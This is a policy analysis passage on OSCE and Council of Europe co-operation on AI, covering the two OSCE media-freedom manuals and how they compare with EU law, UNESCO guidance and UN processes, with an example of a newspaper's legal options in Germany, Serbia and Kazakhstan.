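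The OSCE and the Council of Europe plan their joint work in a standing Co-ordination Group, which meets twice a year. It deals with four areas, which do not include AI: terrorism, human trafficking, the rights of national minorities, and tolerance and non-discrimination. On 24 October 2025, the day the mandate holders adopted their declaration on AI, the group met in Vienna to discuss terrorism and trafficking, according to the Council of Europe's *41st meeting of the Co-ordination Group* (2025).

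Leaders of the OSCE and the Council of Europe met in Chişinău on 14 May 2026, the day before the EU ratified the Framework Convention in the same city. The two secretaries general attended, along with Swiss foreign minister Ignazio Cassis for the OSCE and Moldovan foreign minister Mihai Popșoi for the Council of Europe. They agreed that closer co-operation was essential and discussed avoiding duplication while taking account of the organisations' different mandates and memberships. The OSCE's (2026) account of the meeting covers elections, Ukraine and foreign information manipulation but does not mention AI.

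AI could most easily have come up in discussing information manipulation, since generative tools can produce false material in many languages with little effort. Popșoi said that "democracies must learn to respond together". That is a natural aim for the Council of Europe but a harder one for the OSCE, which includes Russia and Belarus.

The leaders asked the Co-ordination Group to identify "concrete opportunities" for co-operation by its next meeting, in November 2026. Neither organisation appears to have announced the result. Monaco, which presided over the Committee of Ministers from May to November, had made closer co-operation with the OSCE an aim, according to News.mc. The OSCE's Secretary General, Feridun Sinirlioğlu, also called for closer co-operation when he addressed the committee's deputies in Strasbourg on 1 July, though the OSCE summary of his speech does not mention AI.

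The group may not need a fifth area of work to take up AI. Terrorists can use AI to make propaganda, and biased software can discriminate against minorities, so AI already falls within the group's work. Adding media freedom would be a bigger change, because the OSCE has written most about AI in that area.

### Parliamentarians in London

The two parliamentary assemblies have discussed AI more directly. On 15 and 16 December 2025, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe and the UK Parliament held a conference on AI at the House of Commons. Onori spoke there for the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly, alongside the Council of Europe's deputy secretary general and its Commissioner for Human Rights.

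She said that "enacting law merely for the sake of it does not help" and argued that parliaments should first monitor what AI does so that they can make informed decisions. The OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's summary of her speech does not mention the Framework Convention. This is a pity, because many governments need their parliament's approval to ratify a treaty. Members of the two assemblies could press for ratification at home, which an OSCE adviser in CDNET cannot do.

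### Duplication, and the case of human trafficking

The case against separate OSCE work on AI is that most OSCE states belong to the Council of Europe, which already has an AI treaty and a method for applying it. A second set of guidance for the same governments is hard to defend when the United States is demanding budget cuts.

The usual reply is that the OSCE has more members. This is a good reason for it to train officials and question governments about their records, but a poor one for it to publish documents, since an official in Bishkek can download the Council of Europe's guidance as easily as the OSCE's. The OSCE can do the training and questioning through its five field operations in Central Asia, which are in Ashgabat, Astana, Bishkek, Dushanbe and Uzbekistan.

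The OSCE and the Council of Europe both publish on how human trafficking relates to AI. GRETA, a body of independent experts, monitors the Council of Europe's anti-trafficking convention. For a study of online and technology-facilitated trafficking, it sent questionnaires to the convention's 48 parties and to civil society organisations and technology companies, according to KOK's *Report on online and technology based trafficking in human beings*. The parties include Belarus, which is not a Council of Europe member, so the Council of Europe's work on trafficking covers more of the OSCE region than its membership does.

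The OSCE and the Council of Europe have partly divided the subject of AI and human trafficking between them, whether or not they meant to. *New frontiers*, by the OSCE and the Regional Support Office of the Bali Process, a forum on people smuggling and trafficking in Asia and the Pacific, deals with how traffickers may use generative AI. A Council of Europe conference in Malta in June 2025 also looked at the use of AI against traffickers. The Council of Europe's *Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence in Combating Trafficking in Human Beings* (2025) describes a workshop there in which about 20 people from government, civil society, technology companies and universities discussed the benefits and risks.

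The two organisations' work overlaps. The Council of Europe's *GRETA stresses the growing role of technologies and artificial intelligence* also warns that AI helps traffickers, particularly those who exploit children, which is close to the subject of the OSCE's brief. Some overlap does little harm, since police forces and charities can use both texts, but paying for separate research into the same methods would be wasteful.

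The OSCE and the Council of Europe are also best placed to avoid such waste on trafficking, because their Co-ordination Group already covers it. At the group's meeting in Vienna in October 2025, Malta, then chairing the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, and Finland, then chairing the OSCE, held the group's first side event on trafficking, according to *41st meeting of the CoE-OSCE Coordination Group held in Vienna* (2025), published by Malta's Presidency of the Council of Europe. It is unclear whether the OSCE contributed to the Council of Europe's September 2026 brief on AI and trafficking.

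## OSCE media-freedom guidance beside EU law, UNESCO and UN processes

The OSCE has written more about AI and media freedom than about AI in any other field, mostly in two manuals from the Representative's office. The first came out in January 2022, before the EU had adopted its main laws on platforms and AI. The second came out in October 2025, when the office could judge those laws.

### The 2022 manual

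Work on the first manual began with an online event in July 2020, after which the office invited comments from all interested parties (OSCE press release, 2020). The same year it published *Spotlight on Artificial Intelligence and Freedom of Expression* (OSCE, 2020), a 72-page paper with preliminary recommendations. Teresa Ribeiro, then the Representative, launched the finished manual on 26 January 2022. In the OSCE's *Safeguarding freedom of expression in the age of artificial intelligence* (2022), she linked how platforms curate and moderate information to "global peace, stability and comprehensive security".

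*Spotlight on Artificial Intelligence and freedom of expression* (Pirkova, Kettemann and colleagues, 2022) focuses on how platforms use AI to remove posts and choose what each user sees. It calls on states to require transparency and human rights assessments from platforms, and not to push them into automated filtering that removes lawful speech.

When the 2022 manual came out, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act were still proposals and the European Commission had not yet proposed the Media Freedom Act, so the manual could not have copied finished EU rules. UNESCO's member states had adopted their Recommendation on AI ethics only two months earlier. The manual came out ten months before ChatGPT, so it is of limited help with chatbots that answer questions about the news.

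### The 2025 manual and the Vienna conference

The second manual followed a 2024 OSCE workshop in Sarajevo on Big Tech and media freedom. The Representative's office produced it with the Forum on Information and Democracy, a Paris-based non-profit that Reporters Without Borders helped to found. They intended it for all 57 participating States from the start, according to the Forum's *Media & Big Tech* (2024).

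The resulting manual, *Safeguarding Media Freedom in the Age of Big Tech Platforms and AI* (Schiffrin, Kostic and colleagues, 2025), draws on more than 150 experts, interviews with platforms and over 30 written submissions. Julia Haas, the adviser who attended the Council of Europe's AI committee in April 2026, was one of its six authors. According to its disclaimer, the manual does not necessarily represent the official position of the OSCE or its participating States.

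Braathu launched it on 22 October 2025 at a conference in Vienna with more than 140 participants. According to the OSCE's *Conference Report*, Anya Schiffrin of Columbia University called it a "flexible menu", and a representative of Ofcom, the British communications regulator, suggested that each state carry out at least one recommendation of its choice. Participants in a workshop on human autonomy went further, calling for a global regulatory framework to protect freedom of thought, as enforceable as the rules on nuclear technology.

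The manual covers whether people can find journalism online, whether journalism can pay for itself, and whether journalists are safe from online abuse. On AI, Schiffrin and colleagues are mainly concerned with services that summarise the news. They cite research from 2025 in which such summaries cut traffic to news sites by up to half. They want states to make AI services link to their sources by default, draw on several news outlets and handle complaints from publishers quickly.

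They also want publishers to have the right to know whether an AI system uses their articles, to have their work used only if they have agreed in advance, and to receive fair payment. This is close to the joint declaration's request for consent and compensation, but with more detail on how it would work. For example, the right to know would cover articles that a chatbot looks up to answer a question, as well as those in its training data.

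Publishers have found such payments hard to negotiate. When Schiffrin and colleagues were writing, OpenAI had agreements with 34 publishers, and most deals in the industry involved large publishers or large markets. Danish publishers tried to negotiate with OpenAI as a group because they feared it would otherwise ignore a small country, and they had to ask for mediation. The manual therefore also recommends a tax on large platforms to fund journalism. Austria's tax on digital advertising raised €124.1 million in 2024, of which about €20 million went to a fund for the media's digital transformation.

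In the longer term, Schiffrin and colleagues want states to fund alternatives to Big Tech's infrastructure and consider breaking up companies that control several parts of the market. These ideas go well beyond AI and beyond what most governments have been willing to do.

### What the manual takes from EU law

Schiffrin and colleagues say they drew "particular inspiration" from the EU and its member states, along with Britain, Australia and Canada. Of the eight main examples of legislation in their annex, three are EU laws and two come from Austria and Germany.

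They draw most on the Digital Services Act, a 2022 regulation on online platforms. Its Articles 34 and 35 require the largest platforms and search engines to assess and reduce risks to fundamental rights, including media freedom. Schiffrin and colleagues argue that these articles, together with the Media Freedom Act, may already oblige platforms to give journalism due prominence. They suggest that states use such rules to impose further measures, provided that neither governments nor platforms can abuse them. But they point out that the articles leave open which media should benefit, and that platforms' reports under the act give "only a rather blurry picture" of online violence.

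Schiffrin and colleagues are more critical of the European Media Freedom Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. Under Article 18, media organisations can declare that they are independent and subject to editorial standards. A very large platform must then usually give them 24 hours to reply before it removes their content for breaking its rules. Schiffrin and colleagues object that the platform still makes the final decision, which risks "further entrenching the power asymmetries". They also warn that the act's protection of journalists' sources has a loophole for poorly defined "exceptional and urgent cases".

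Early experience partly supports the first criticism. Six months after Article 18 took effect, the European Broadcasting Union complained that major platforms were still delaying compliance, according to Digital Watch's *EMFA guidance sets expectations for Big Tech media protections*.

The manual has AI in its title but mentions the AI Act only once, in a sentence on the duty to summarise training data. Two of the act's requirements are directly relevant to the press.

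The first concerns copyright. Companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting publishers' refusals to have their articles mined. They must also publish a summary of their training data. Both requirements have applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The summary lists the main websites a developer has collected data from but not individual articles, so it falls short of the right to know described in the manual.

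The second requirement is labelling. Providers of generative AI must mark their output in a form that machines can detect. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amendment adopted that summer gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks. The links requested in the manual would add something, because readers can learn from a label that a machine wrote a summary but not whose reporting it used.

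On copyright, the manual's demand for prior consent goes beyond the opt-out in the EU's 2019 copyright directive. Schiffrin and colleagues also report criticism that the directive does too little about the unequal bargaining power between publishers and platforms.

### What UNESCO recommends

The manual relies on UNESCO's 2023 guidelines on governing digital platforms, especially for the principle that regulators should be independent of political and economic interests. It does not cite the UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence.

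The omission has little effect on the manual's content, because the Recommendation has only a short chapter on communication and information. Under that chapter, states should ensure that those who build and use AI respect freedom of expression when they generate, moderate or rank content automatically. States should also make sure users can find diverse viewpoints, learn why a platform removed a post, and appeal. Other passages call for media literacy and for conditions in which journalists can report on AI's benefits and harms.

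The Recommendation is much more cautious than the manual on payment. It asks states to assess how AI affects the owners of works used in training, but does not ask them to require consent or compensation.

Citing the UNESCO Recommendation would still have been politically useful. UNESCO's members, including every Central Asian state, adopted it by consensus, so a government in that region could hardly dismiss it as an EU text.

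### One newspaper in three countries

If a company's AI service summarises a newspaper's articles despite a machine-readable notice on the newspaper's website refusing this, the newspaper's options depend heavily on where it is located.

Copyright everywhere protects the wording of an article, not the facts in it. A close paraphrase may infringe copyright, but a two-sentence summary in fresh words probably does not. The newspaper may have a better case over the copies the company made to produce the summary.

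In Germany, the newspaper can sue under the laws that implement the 2019 directive. Its notice should rule out the general exception for text and data mining. German publishers also have their own right over the online use of their articles, apart from very short extracts. In 2025 a Hungarian court asked the EU's Court of Justice how that right applies to a chatbot's answers.

The AI Act is less useful to the newspaper because it gives no right to payment, although the European Commission can fine a model's developer for ignoring its copyright duties. If the service belongs to a very large search engine, the Digital Services Act also applies, and the Commission enforces that too. The Media Freedom Act is of little help because Article 18 concerns the removal of content. Competition law is another route, and Schiffrin and colleagues note that independent publishers complained to the EU in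 July 2025 about Google's AI summaries.

In Serbia, the newspaper can sue under national copyright law. Serbia is a candidate for EU membership, so EU law influences its legislation but does not yet bind the country. The AI Act could apply to the company if it also offers its model in the EU, but that would not give the newspaper a claim in Serbia.

Serbia does belong to the Council of Europe. The European Court of Human Rights treats copyright as property, so the newspaper could complain to the court if Serbian courts failed to protect its copyright. The case would be against Serbia rather than the company, and it could take years.

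In **Kazakhstan**, the newspaper depends on national law. The country has a copyright law and, since January 2026, an AI law that lets rights holders forbid the use of their works for training. This is closer to the EU's opt-out than to the OSCE manual's opt-in. The newspaper cannot take a case to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. Kazakhstan took part in a meeting of the Council of Europe's AI committee in April 2026, but this created no legal duties.

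| Text | Germany | Serbia | Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Binding; the Commission enforces the duties on models | Not national law; may reach companies that also operate in the EU | Same as Serbia |
| EU copyright directive | Enforceable in court through German law | Not binding; Serbian copyright law applies | Not binding; Kazakh copyright and AI laws apply |
| European Convention on Human Rights | Enforceable against the state | Enforceable against the state | Does not apply |
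| Framework Convention | Not yet in force | Not yet in force | Not yet in force; joining would require an invitation |
| UNESCO Recommendation | Non-binding | Non-binding | Non-binding |
| OSCE commitments on media freedom | Politically binding | Politically binding | Politically binding |
| The 2025 manual | Advice | Advice | Advice |

The OSCE texts have the same status in all three countries, and the newspaper could not enforce them in any. The Representative could raise the matter with the government, most plausibly if AI summaries threatened the survival of independent media. But the participating States have never promised to make AI companies pay for journalism, so the Representative could offer only advice on that point.

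### The OSCE in UN talks on AI

The OSCE has been an observer at the UN General Assembly since 1993, so it can attend and speak but not vote. In 2024, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, which sets common aims for digital technology and commits them to creating the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. Governments negotiated the Compact and other organisations could comment, but it is unclear whether any OSCE body did.

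The OSCE cannot have a seat on the scientific panel because the panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity. The Global Dialogue is more open because it admits participants other than governments. It is unclear whether the OSCE had any part in the Dialogue's July 2026 meeting in Geneva.

The OSCE's documented contributions to UN debates on AI have come from individual office-holders. Braathu took part in the joint declaration, and Onori spoke at the Internet Governance Forum event. Neither activity gave it a role in talks between governments.

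Military AI would fit the OSCE's long experience of arms control, but its 57 participating states could hardly have brought a common position to the UN. Russia voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on military AI in December 2024, while most other OSCE states supported it. The OSCE might contribute more by sharing its experience with voluntary measures on cyber incidents, since governments could try similar measures for military AI without first agreeing on a treaty.

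### Whether the guidance exports EU rules

Governments could object that the 2025 manual promotes EU rules in countries that never agreed to them, but none appears to have done so publicly. The United States is perhaps the most likely to object, since the Trump administration has repeatedly attacked the Digital Services Act as censorship.

The manual's funding gives the objection some support. Six EU countries, Switzerland and Norway paid for it, and none of the funders is in the Western Balkans, the South Caucasus or Central Asia. The experts were more varied. The steering committee included Begaim Usenova, who runs a media policy institute in Kyrgyzstan, and those consulted included Diana Okremova, who heads a media law centre in Kazakhstan.

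Braathu says in the OSCE's *Promoting availability and accessibility of public interest journalism* (2025) that the guidance rests on "international human rights standards and OSCE commitments". Camille Grenier, who directs the Forum on Information and Democracy, makes the same argument but adds a third basis, the Declaration of the Partnership for Information and Democracy. The Forum's *Launch of OSCE Policy Manual* (2025) lists all three. Adding the Declaration weakens the argument slightly, because Russia, among others, has not joined the partnership.

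Braathu is right about the manual's aims. In Istanbul in 1999 the participating States, including non-EU countries such as Kazakhstan and the United States, called media freedom "a basic condition for pluralistic and democratic societies". His answer works less well for the manual's methods, because no OSCE commitment requires a digital tax, a choice of ranking algorithms or consent before AI training. But the methods don't all come from EU law either. The demand for prior consent goes further than EU law, and Australia pioneered the bargaining codes that the manual discusses.

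A more practical objection comes from people who worked on the manual. Schiffrin and colleagues warn that where courts are weak or the media are already captured, copying EU platform rules "may threaten media freedom rather than strengthen it". They cite work on the Western Balkans by Bojana Kostic, who co-wrote the manual, and Ana Toskic, one of its experts. According to the OSCE, lawmakers in the region are already negotiating bills modelled on the Digital Services Act.

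In Russia, a 2017 law made news aggregators liable for spreading false news but exempted links to state-registered media, which gave companies such as Yandex a reason to favour those outlets. A rule that promotes "trustworthy" journalism could have the same effect wherever the government decides which outlets count as trustworthy.

The manual therefore recommends different measures for different countries. It describes transparency and user choice as suitable almost everywhere, because they do not require a list of approved media. It reserves stronger measures, such as making platforms rank journalism higher, for states with independent regulators and reliable courts. Kazakhstan would have difficulty meeting those conditions. In April 2026 the UK government and 14 others named it among the countries that had arrested, prosecuted and convicted journalists.

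This caution is sensible, but it makes the manual least useful where the press is in the most trouble. The Representative's office has promised to help states adapt the recommendations to local conditions, and 86 percent of respondents to a survey after the Vienna conference considered such regional and national support important. The office also offers both manuals, a glossary and a list of dos and don'ts through the OSCE's *Resource Hub*.
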